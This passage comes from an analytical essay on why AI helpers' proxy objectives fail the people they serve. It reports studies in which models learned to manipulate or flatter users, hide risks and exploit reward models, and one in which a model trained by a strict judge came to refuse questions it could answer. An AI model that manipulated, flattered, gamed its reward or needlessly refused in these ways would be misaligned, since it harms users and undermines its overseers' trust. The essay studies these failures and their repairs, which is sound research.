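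A third setting comes closest to a reward for influence. Simulated users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying smoking. Those who did it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Changing users' behaviour was a means to approval, so the model had a control incentive over what they did. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic. More generally, they designed their simulations to include users who reward harm. Their experiments are good evidence that a model can learn in training to find such users if they exist, but don't show how many real users are like this.

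OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

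The review before release also relied heavily on approval. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at the time. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should make momentary flattery less rewarding, but as with recommender systems, a longer horizon can also reward changing people so that they are easier to satisfy later.

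### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or criticized them. Compared with people who were criticized, those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship on another. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

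These participants did not discount the flattery, and many described the flattering chatbots as objective or fair. In another of the experiments, telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person reduced their trust in it but not its influence on their judgement. However, the comparison chatbot actively disapproved of what people had done, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so.

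*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot, which gives a fairer comparison. In one of its experiments, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did. The measures differed from those of Cheng and colleagues, so the results don't conflict directly, but they suggest caution about the size of the earlier effects.

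Their main experiment lasted three weeks and assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with others. The flattering chatbot had no measurable effect on their intellectual humility.

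Over those three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by the flattering chatbot, and throughout the study they reported stronger intentions to follow their chatbot's advice than users of the other two chatbots did. This suggests they did not learn to ignore flattery, though three weeks may be too short for bad advice to show its results. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed ChatGPT's flattery. Some came to regard its feedback as meaningless, while others welcomed the flattery.

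Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three chatbots, without labels, and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering one, so a company that picked its next model by such a vote would release it. People who chose the flattering chatbot more often said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often mentioned objective advice.

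## Is control over the beneficiary the common cause?

Many of the failures so far look alike. A recommender can earn more clicks by changing a user's tastes, a goal-inferring helper can satisfy more people by turning B-seekers into A-seekers, and a chatbot can earn better ratings by talking users into something they will enjoy. Each raises a score about people by changing the people. Anyone who suspects that this explains all the failures could argue as follows:

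1. Every care proxy depends on something about the beneficiary, such as their choices, beliefs, goals or payoffs.
2. The helper can affect that thing.
3. Changing it is sometimes a cheaper way to raise the score than serving the person.
4. A strong optimizer finds the cheapest way to raise its score and uses it.
5. So a strongly optimized helper will sometimes change the beneficiary instead of serving them.

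Care proxies depend on the beneficiary almost by definition, because a score unrelated to a person couldn't stand in for their good. But they depend on different things. Empowerment in its original form depends on what a person could do, and equality depends on what several people receive. Neither formula includes anyone's beliefs or goals. The helper can almost certainly affect the things these proxies depend on, since a helper that couldn't affect anything about a person couldn't help them.

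The argument depends mainly on the claim that controlling the beneficiary is the easiest way to score well, which is true only in some cases. Steering B-seekers toward A, for example, isn't the best strategy if asking them what they want carries a smaller penalty. An assistant that knows which coffee a customer likes can order it more easily than it can change the customer's taste. Whether an optimizer finds the easiest way depends on its training. Krueger and colleagues' programs often failed to learn behaviour that would have raised their scores, though this is less reassuring as optimizers improve.

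With those qualifications, the argument shows that control over a person can lead to failure. For control to be the common cause, it would have to operate in every failure, and the argument doesn't rule out a helper that harms someone without changing their mind, or harms someone other than its beneficiary.

### Tracing an incentive through a diagram

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) show how to check whether an agent could gain by changing something. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. One variable is the agent's decision, and at least one is its utility, the score it maximizes.

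*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of this work, gives the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects the results, so the lecturer has a control incentive over attendance. Illness also affects attendance, and the lecturer would gladly prevent it, but has no control incentive over it because putting a lecture online doesn't make anyone ill or well.

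Formally, an agent has a control incentive over a variable X if, for every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision d such that

𝔼[U with X as it would have been under d] ≠ 𝔼[U]

where U is the score and both averages take into account what the agent has observed. Everything except X's effect on the score stays as it is under the optimal policy. In the A and B example, the best policy is to convert the B-seekers and give everyone A, which scores 1. If the helper still gave everyone A but people had the goals they would have had without the steering, the score would be 0.5. The two numbers differ, so the helper has a control incentive over people's goals.

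The diagram for such a helper consists of four chains:

- original goal → person's behaviour → helper's action
- original goal → later goal → score
- helper's action → outcome → score
- helper's action → later goal → score

The harmful path runs from the helper's action through the person's later goal to the score. For example, the helper praises A, the person comes to want A, and giving them A then counts as a success.

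Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive over X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and from there to the score. The test can therefore rule out an incentive, but it can't confirm that one exists, because that also depends on the actual numbers behind the arrows. It also can't compare the strength of two incentives, and it requires the designer to know what affects what.

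Finding a control incentive also doesn't show whether that incentive is good or bad. The goal-inferring helper has a control incentive over the outcome too, and would be useless without one, so somebody has to decide which paths to the outcome the helper should not exploit.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that the same graphical test applies to intention, because an agent intends an effect only if the effect helps it achieve utility. Neither control incentives nor intention covers side effects. Suppose a helper does all of a man's cooking and its score counts only good dinners. He forgets how to cook, but his skill has no effect on the score, so the helper has no control incentive over it and doesn't intend the loss. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, therefore adds the concept of an impact incentive, which covers an agent's influence on something, whether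 the influence serves the score or is only a by-product.

### Ignoring effects that run through the person

The obvious way to fix a harmful path is to remove it. For a recommender, Everitt and colleagues suggest replacing real clicks in the reward with clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The recommender is then still rewarded for choosing posts the user would like, but not for changing the user's preferences. The model has to exclude the effects of earlier posts, which designers might achieve by training it on posts shown one at a time.

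Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this into a general method. They call part of the world delicate if nobody can easily write a reward for it and deliberate action can easily damage it. A person's political beliefs are an example. If Z is the delicate part, the path-specific score of an action a is

𝔼[U(a, Z_ā)]

where ā is a default action and Z_ā is what Z would have been after the default. The helper gets credit for everything that a achieves except by changing Z. In Carey's words, the agent chooses by "imagining that it cannot influence" the delicate variable.

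In one of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1, and the short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. A designer could penalize pushing here, but nobody can write a similar penalty for giving users the wrong political beliefs without deciding which beliefs are wrong.

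Several earlier repairs, including the one by Armstrong and colleagues, are versions of the same idea and share its problem of having to estimate something that never happens. Without further assumptions, no experiment can show what a user would have clicked on after seeing a series of posts if their opinions had stayed the same.

*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows how the estimate can go wrong. A program matches new players of a game with stronger opponents, and a player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon may decide to buy one. To stop the program from exploiting this, the designers have it predict purchases from how the player ranked the weapons before the match. This works if the expensive weapon is only a flashier sword. But if it is a mace, the match both changes the player's ranking and teaches them how to use a mace. These changes always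 occur together in the program's data, so it can't determine which one leads to purchases. If it attributes purchases to the knowledge, holding the ranking fixed makes no difference and it keeps promoting the mace.

In the comments on the post, a researcher who helped develop the graphical test agrees that an agent without a control incentive can still influence people as a side effect. The critics reply that the danger is greater, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the player on purpose.

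Side effects also mattered when Farquhar and colleagues tried their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. They selected recommenders by a score that ignored changes in visitors' interests, and tried three ways of estimating what those interests would otherwise have been. All three slowed the change in interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations changed visitors' interests somewhat, because the simulated visitors become more interested in whatever they see. A more accurate recommender shows them the same topics more often and so changes their interests faster, whether or not this raises its score.

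For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say that cutting the path makes a helper safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. That is plausible for settled party loyalties but less so for a person working through a private problem, since talking to a language model that didn't argue for any values temporarily shifted people's value priorities.

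### Removing the helper's control

In the news site experiment, part of the harm remained after an incentive was removed. The other failures can be tested in a similar way with thought experiments that hold something about the person constant, so that the helper can't change it.

| Failure | What the test fixes | Result | What else the failure needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering people toward easy goals | Their goals | Disappears | A score that uses their goals as they stand afterward |
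| Blocking a commitment | The person's goals and beliefs | Remains | A score that values options above their use |
| Levelling down | Everyone's goals and beliefs | Remains | Too much weight on equality |
| Dependence | The person's skill | Disappears | A score that omits life without the helper |
| Flattery for approval | The user's beliefs and plans | Remains | Users who reward agreement |
| Manipulation for an influence reward | The person's reactions | No objective left to test | A score that ignores what the influence does |
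| Freezing a bystander | The beneficiary's goals and beliefs | Remains | A score that omits the bystander |

Steering best supports the thesis that control over the beneficiary is the common cause. If people's goals are fixed and the helper infers them correctly, it gains nothing by praising A. Uninfluenceable learning gives a similar protection. But steering also needs a score that uses people's changed goals. If the score uses the goals they started with, the helper gains nothing by steering, even though it can still change their goals.

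A helper that maximizes empowerment can keep the woman at the junction out of the room with the locking door by talking her out of going in or by blocking the door. Talking her out of it works by changing her goals, so the helper has a control incentive over them. If her goals are fixed, the helper blocks the door instead, as Heitzig and Potham's helper also would.

Levelling down doesn't require the allocator to change anyone's mind either. If the allocator is scored only on equality, cutting Ann's payoff to Ben's level raises its score whatever they think. Flattery can also work without changing beliefs, as it did with the man who had already decided to leave his job. Yang and colleagues' goal-inferring helper froze the bystander even though the beneficiary's goal was fixed and the helper could see it.

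Dependence fits the thesis less well than the table suggests. The harm does occur through the person's skill, because a helper can't weaken a skill that never fades or hold back one that never grows. But a helper rewarded for success in its presence may have no control incentive over skill. In the coaching example, the helper does the task itself and succeeds equally often however skilled the person is, so the lost chance to learn is a side effect. Designers can correct this by also counting the tasks the person faces alone, but that adds an arrow from skill to the score and so gives the helper a control incentive over the person that it didn't have before.

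For an influence reward, the test can't separate control from the rest of the objective. The score measures how much the helper changes a person's behaviour, so holding that behaviour fixed leaves the helper nothing to maximize. This objective does reward control, but that isn't enough to cause harm. In the simulated orchard, the agent with the influence reward influenced the others by showing them where apples were.

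### Minds and circumstances

A defender of the thesis can reply that blocking a door or cutting a payoff is also control over a person. This is true in the sense that it controls the person's circumstances. A helper controls someone's circumstances when it changes what they can reach, own or receive, and controls their mind when it changes what they believe, want or habitually do. Skill belongs partly to both kinds of control, since a person carries it with them like a belief but uses it like a tool.

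The thesis fits nearly every failure in the table if control includes control over the beneficiary's circumstances as well as their mind. The frozen bystander is an exception because the helper controls somebody other than the beneficiary. If control means only control over minds, the thesis is false, since blocking commitments and levelling down don't require it.

But in that broad sense, the thesis also fits nearly every kind of help. Fetching a key for someone, clearing their hallway and holding their ladder all change their circumstances. A helper without such control can neither harm nor help the person. Since this control is present in both failures and successes, it can't explain why one helper opens a door and another blocks it.

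A better test is to vary the objective while keeping the control the same. The allocator whose score is the sum of two payoffs minus λ times the gap between them levels down at λ = 1.1 but not at λ = 0.9, although it has the same power over the same people. Comparing different levels of control under the same objective also counts against the broad thesis. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, the empowerment helper harmed bystanders less often when it could move any box than when it could move only those next to it.

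A more careful defender might say the problem is control the person hasn't accepted. This fits an objection in *What Do People Actually Want From AI* (2026), where 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, because they wanted to make their own decisions or worried about bias. This version also distinguishes the AI trainer that Diana chose from the system that converts Bob. But then missing consent explains the failure, and control is only what the person should have been asked about.

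### Other candidates for a common cause

One rival explanation is that the objective omits something the person values. It accounts well for dependence, where the score leaves out skill, and for harm to bystanders. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem also gives it a precise mechanism, which the control thesis lacks. It accounts less well for the allocator at λ = 1.1, which levels down even though its score includes both people's payoffs. Counting the wrong balance between payoffs and equality as an omission would cover this case, but then every mistaken objective would omit something, and the explanation would be as broad as control over circumstances.

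An objective may also fail because it contains the right things in the wrong form. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies a case in which the score gives a small reward for a step towards a goal. In an everyday version, a traveller has a 1 in 50 chance each day of getting leave from work. When leave is granted, the traveller spends a day packing, which is worth −1, goes on a trip worth 20, and returns to work. Always taking the trip gives an average of 19 every 52 days, or about 0.37 a day.

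Suppose a helper plans the traveller's days, and its score mistakenly gives +1 instead of −1 for a day spent packing. By that score, always taking the trip is worth 21 every 52 days, or 0.40 a day, while packing forever is worth 1 a day. So the helper keeps the traveller packing and never lets the trip begin. The traveller gets −1 a day, the worst result possible. This happens even though the helper doesn't change what the traveller wants and its score includes the trip.

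Marklund and colleagues don't discuss empowerment, but the blocked door is a similar case because the helper is rewarded when the person has options, not when they use them. They also prove that a standard way of learning rewards from people's choices can make the same mistake of treating a means as an end. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, the method may infer that she likes the taste of vegetables. A goal-inferring helper could therefore stop people short of their goals for the same reason as an empowerment helper, without trying to change those goals.

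A third candidate for the common cause is that these objectives don't compare outcomes with how people would have fared otherwise. Carroll and colleagues note that influence has to be judged against a baseline, and they use a policy of doing nothing. Under their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes a person's preferences develop differently than they would have under inaction. This definition is broader than a control incentive because it covers side effects as well as deliberate steering.

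A helper could be required to leave everyone at least as well off as they would have been without it, judged by the goals they would have had in its absence. It could not then block a door the woman would otherwise have used, cut Ann's payoff or freeze a bystander. If the comparison also covered the time after the helper leaves, the requirement would prevent some dependence too. This requirement addresses more of the cases in the table than either of the other two explanations.

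We still can't infer that its absence is the common cause, because one restriction can prevent unrelated problems. Keeping every hospital patient in bed would prevent falls, football injuries and car crashes. The condition also forbids some actions many people would want a helper to take, such as taking 1 from Ann to save Ben's life. And it doesn't specify what to compare the helper with. A helper could pass when compared with doing nothing but fail when compared with Kanwal and Tran's human tutor.

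### What a helper loses when the path is cut

Even where control over the person is part of the problem, removing the helper's incentive to use it has a drawback, because a helper that ignores its effects on people's minds also ignores the good ones.

Suppose designers treat the hiker's beliefs as delicate, to stop the app from deceiving her about the bridge. An honest warning helps her only by changing what she believes, but the path-specific score is calculated as if she believed whatever she would have believed had the app kept quiet. A warning therefore adds nothing to the score, and if sending one uses any battery power, the app won't send it. The designers can't solve this by counting effects that pass through her beliefs, because lies also work by changing what she believes.

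Skill raises the same difficulty. If the helper is absent for half of a person's tasks, coaching the person gives an average success rate of 75%, while doing the tasks for them gives 62.5%. Under a path-specific score that fixed the person's skill at 30%, doing the tasks would still score 62.5%, but coaching would score only 50%. The helper would then do the tasks, bringing back the dependence that designers had prevented by counting the tasks the person faces alone.

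A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post describes a milder case. A site suggests up to five posts in a row, and the reader leaves after the first one they don't click. The reader clicks on each cat post half the time. They click on the first panda post only 40% of the time, but if they do, they become fond of pandas and click on all the rest. Panda posts get 2 clicks on average and cat posts just under 1. A recommender that ignores changes in the reader's opinions values the panda posts at only 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats. A designer would want this if the panda posts were conspiracy theories instead. But some readers would be glad to have discovered pandas, and a tutoring program that worked this way would never start a pupil on a subject that takes time to enjoy.

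Choosing a more generous default doesn't restore the incentive to teach. If the default is a good human tutor, the path-specific score is calculated as if the pupil already knows whatever the tutor would have taught. The helper then gains nothing by teaching it, and might set exercises suited to that hypothetical pupil instead of the real one. Kanwal and Tran instead use the change a tutor would have caused as the centre of a permitted range. Their helper can gain by teaching as long as the pupil doesn't change much more than they would have with a tutor, but within that range it again has a control incentive over the pupil.

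## Combining objectives and limiting optimization

Cutting a harmful causal path works only if designers know which path causes the harm. Other repairs keep the proxy and either combine it with other proxies or limit how hard the helper optimizes it. These repairs also help test whether different proxies fail in the same situations. Combining proxies should help only if they fail in different situations, because then a policy that exploits one should score badly on another.

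### Scoring a helper three ways

Suppose an AI helper looks after Vera and Tom, who live in a care home. Its designers give each policy three scores from 0 to 10: one for the residents' empowerment, one for how often they get what the helper infers they want, and one for how equally they fare. The scores below are invented.

| Policy | Empowerment | Inferred-goal success | Equality | Average | Worst score | Real benefit |
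|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes residents where they ask to go | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.7 | 6 | 7 |
| Blocks irreversible choices, such as Vera's plan to move in with her daughter | 9 | 3 | 8 | 6.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives both a tablet with thousands of films and praises it until they want nothing else | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9.3 | 9 | 2 |

Averaging the scores rates ordinary help and blocking equally, because blocking's high empowerment score makes up for the goals it frustrates. Comparing their worst scores favors ordinary help, 6 to 3. But both methods choose the tablets, which score well on all three objectives. Every tap leads to a different screen, which satisfies the empowerment objective. Both residents have what they now want, which satisfies goal inference, and they have the same thing, which satisfies the prosocial reward.

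The tablets score well on each proxy because of a different weakness. Empowerment counts differences nobody cares about, the success score uses goals the helper has changed, and the equality measure doesn't reflect how little each resident has. So proxies can fail on the same policy even when their failures have different causes.

Combining the three proxies still makes policies that exploit the objective rarer. If one policy in 100 exploits each proxy, and the errors are independent, one in a million exploits all three. A designer comparing a hundred policies probably won't encounter one, but a search through a billion will find about a thousand. If the proxies always fail together, one policy in 100 exploits all three, and combining them doesn't help.

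Taking the lowest score also requires scoring every objective on the same scale. If equality were scored from 0 to 100 and the others from 0 to 10, its score would rarely be the lowest and would hardly affect the choice.

Combining proxies also cannot protect something that every proxy omits. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender, optimizing any two of the four attributes eventually leaves people worse off. The same happens to the old woman whose helper raises only comfort and safety. Her utility falls from 16 to 14.1. If the helper's objective also includes company, each of the three attributes ends at 5.8 and her utility rises to 17.3, but she has no independence. If an omitted attribute can fall without limit, omitting just one is still enough to leave her far worse off.

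### Judges that share a blind spot

Most experiments on combining scores have used reward models, which are trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer a person will prefer. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into a reward model, forming a group called an ensemble. They had a chatbot write many summaries of a text and picked the one with the highest average score. A larger reward model scored this summary above the chatbot's usual output 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for summaries picked using a single reward model.

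Ensembles of reward models reduced the exploitation of reward errors but did not end it. A chatbot trained to be helpful came to write about half of its answers as lists, although only 8% of answers in the human comparisons were lists. Summaries doubled in length. All five reward models gave higher scores to these features, so averaging the scores didn't help. Taking the lowest of the five scores worked less well overall than the other ways of combining them.

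Using models from different developers did not solve the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned school mathematics from the average verdict of four evaluators, one of which was the model itself. Training was smoother than with one evaluator. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much a panel can help. If J judges each have error variance σ² and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the panel's average error is

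σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

At ρ = 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is worth more than two. Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are exactly those that accurate judges would give a better answer. Designers therefore need a measure of quality from outside the panel. If that measure is noisy, its noise looks the same as an error that the whole panel shares, so Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside measures with independent errors.

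When a judge wrongly rejects a few correct answers, a model trained on its judgments can learn to refuse many questions it could answer. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with another model as the judge. The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that one model answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously got right. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused.

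A majority vote of five equally strict judges caused nearly the same loss, because they doubted the same answers. The model's overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem. A panel slightly doubtful about lifelong vows might similarly teach a helper never to support one, even if each judge would accept many such vows.

All of these panels combined several estimates of the same thing. Empowerment, goal success and equality measure different things, so their errors probably overlap less. Combining them may therefore protect people better than adding a sixth judge, though none of these experiments tested that.

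### How far a learned reward can go

Designers can also limit the optimization itself, which raises the question of how much is safe. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the classic answer. They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimized a chatbot against the smaller ones. They measured how far the chatbot had moved by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its new and original behaviour. The gold score followed one of two curves:

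picking the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly errors overtake it. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores.

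*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the role of data. In their model, if a designer has M comparisons and allows a divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward is at most

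σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in the quality of answers and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The divergence a designer can safely allow therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. In their experiments, the best achievable gold score closely followed this pattern as M rose from 600 to 300,000. That is 500 times as much data, but it only about doubles the logarithm, and doubling it again would take 90 billion comparisons.

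Both studies used a large reward model in place of people, so they show what happens when a small model differs from a large one but can't detect errors that both models share.

The simplest way to limit optimization is to stop training early, near the peak. Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty on divergence had much the same effect in their setting, because it halted progress earlier along the same curve, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Stopping early gives up any real improvement that further training would have brought. It also keeps the helper close to its starting policy, so that policy has to be acceptable.

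Finding the peak requires a measure of the person's real good. In the old woman's home, the right time to stop is midway, but the rising proxy doesn't show that she is about to become worse off. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization because they can't locate the breaking point in advance. In Marklund and colleagues' model, limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes, but designers still have to find that amount.

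### Choosing less than the best

Heitzig and Potham limit optimization with soft maximization. Their helper chooses each action with probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term human power, in bits, expected to follow from that action.

Suppose a thousand ordinary actions are equally good, and one harmful action looks 5 bits better because of an error in the measure. The helper picks the harmful action 3% of the time at β = 1, 51% at β = 2 and 97% at β = 3. A designer who raised β gradually to make the helper more useful could turn it from fairly safe to almost certainly harmful in two steps.

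Soft maximization also makes the helper choose worse actions when its measure is right. As β approaches zero, the helper chooses at random among all its available actions, so the method relies on random actions being safe. That is reasonable for a robot with five moves on a grid, but not for one with access to medicines, which could give someone the wrong drug.

Quantilization limits optimization by having the helper choose among ordinary actions rather than random ones. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the idea, which comes from Jessica Taylor. The designer chooses a reference distribution of actions, such as what human carers usually do. The helper ranks those actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

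Picking this way makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference. If one ordinary action in 10,000 is disastrous but scores well, a helper choosing from the top 10% takes it at most one time in 1,000. Choosing from the top 1% raises that limit to one in 100, and choosing from the top 0.01% can make the disaster certain. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the same idea to an agent whose reward readings are false in some states. The agent picks at random among the states with high readings, and loses little on average if false readings are rare.

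In exchange, the helper gives up any plan that is much better than what people ordinarily do. The guarantee fails if gaming the score is already common. If one carer in 100 forges the residents' satisfaction forms, and those forms get the highest marks, forgery makes up the entire top 1% of ordinary behaviour.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to drawing an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It then asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how to choose the acceptable risk. Accepting more risk seems to improve performance until the helper fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizing agent also has no special reason to build the same restraint into agents it makes.

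Small departures from ordinary behavior can also add up. A helper that chooses from the better half of ordinary actions at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence of actions about a million times as likely as it would otherwise be, even though each choice looks cautious.

### Which departures to penalize

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, address this accumulation. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward when a base policy is in charge. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off, by the true reward, than the base policy did. For a proxy with correlation r, they prove that

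true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy and measured in standard deviations. The χ² term measures how much the new policy's occupancy (how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there) differs from the base policy's. If the proxy gain exceeds the penalty, the true reward has also risen. At r = 0.9, the penalty is 0.44 times the square root of χ².

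Developers usually penalize differences in the actions a chatbot or robot takes in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a simulated insulin pump whose proxy rewards saving money on insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the pump's actions, but it lets the patient's blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy counts the unhealthy blood sugar itself as a departure.

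They also prefer χ² to the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it more heavily penalizes making rare situations common. If a situation takes up 0.1% of the time under the base policy and 10% under the new one, χ² is 9.8 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.37.

The table gives true rewards in three simulations, with figures for traffic and insulin in thousands. Higher, meaning closer to zero, is better.

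| Training | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Insulin pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on actions (Kullback–Leibler) | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Penalty on occupancy (χ²) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

For the insulin pump, whether the penalty applied to actions or to occupancy mattered far more than which formula it used, since a Kullback–Leibler penalty on occupancy reached −48.9. For a chatbot that gives single answers, penalizing actions is the same as penalizing occupancy, and a χ² penalty did slightly better than the usual one.

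These figures use the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the strength that way. They could calculate a suggested value from the theorem, but they would need to know r, the proxy's correlation with the true reward.

The pandemic results also show that a penalty can prevent much of the possible improvement. Even the best policy in the table performs much closer to the base policy than to a policy trained on the true reward. The theorem also gives no guarantee for a policy that reaches situations the base policy never reaches.

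Unlike path-specific objectives, an occupancy penalty doesn't require designers to decide which parts of a person's life are delicate. If few residents of ordinary care homes want only a tablet, the penalty discourages the helper from making Vera and Tom want only that. But it discourages rehabilitation just as strongly if few residents learn to walk again. It also does little to discourage handing out tablets in a home where most residents already spend their days in front of a screen.

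### When to stop protecting options

Goal inference and empowerment seem to suit each other, because goal inference works well when the helper knows the goal and empowerment works well when it doesn't. The lunar lander copilot was already a hybrid with a fixed weight on empowerment. A more flexible helper could preserve people's options until it became confident about their goal, then help them achieve it.

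However, a helper's confidence about the person's goal is a poor signal for when to switch away from empowerment. In Du and colleagues' grid of heavy blocks, a helper that considered only two goals, both wrong, could become confident of one of them and block the real one. If it relied on confidence, it would have switched away from empowerment just when the person needed it. A helper could also look for actions that no goal on its list explains well, but a person who is stuck and waiting takes few actions for it to check.

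Heitzig and Potham suggest a smoother mixture, in which the helper weights each goal by its current belief that the person has it. In place of a plain sum over goals, individual power becomes

I = log₂ Σ_g P(g) · C(g)^ζ

where P(g) is that belief and C(g) is the person's chance of attaining the goal, with a discount for delay. Designers could set how quickly the helper learns and forgets people's goals, and so move it anywhere between pure empowerment and pure assistance.

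This mixture can bring back the incentive to steer people. Suppose the woman at the junction is equally likely to want any of eight rooms and can reach only four. Her score is log₂ 0.5 = −1 bit. Opening the doors to the other four raises it to 0. Persuading her to want a room she can already reach also raises it to 0, if the helper updates its beliefs to match her new goal. With the plain sum, opening the doors raises her score from 2 bits to 3, while changing her goal adds nothing directly.

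Commitments make the timing even harder. If letting her through the locking door by mistake would be nine times as bad as stopping her when she means to go, the helper should let her through once it is 90% sure that she means it. Suppose one person in 100 wants to stay behind the door for good, and that such a person reaches for the handle 90% of the time, while anyone else does so by mistake 1% of the time. After she reaches once, the helper is only 48% sure. If she reaches again after a pause, it is 99% sure and should let her through.

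The second attempt is informative because people rarely make the same slip twice. But a fever, a bad month or a persuasive relative could make her reach for the handle twice, as a settled wish would. To distinguish these causes, the helper has to work out why she wants to go in, which the empowerment objective was supposed to make unnecessary. If the helper's model doesn't allow for someone wanting to give up her options permanently, the helper will treat every attempt as a mistake.

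### Several values in one document

Developers can also combine objectives in writing. For example, a company might publish a document that describes how its models should behave and lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Such a list can rule out policies that look good when judged by only one value. Blocking Vera's move to her daughter's home might seem caring, but it conflicts with faithfulness to her intent. Talking her into wanting only a tablet might seem faithful to her intent once she asks for one, but it conflicts with human agency. The list also gives people outside the company a public standard to hold a model to.

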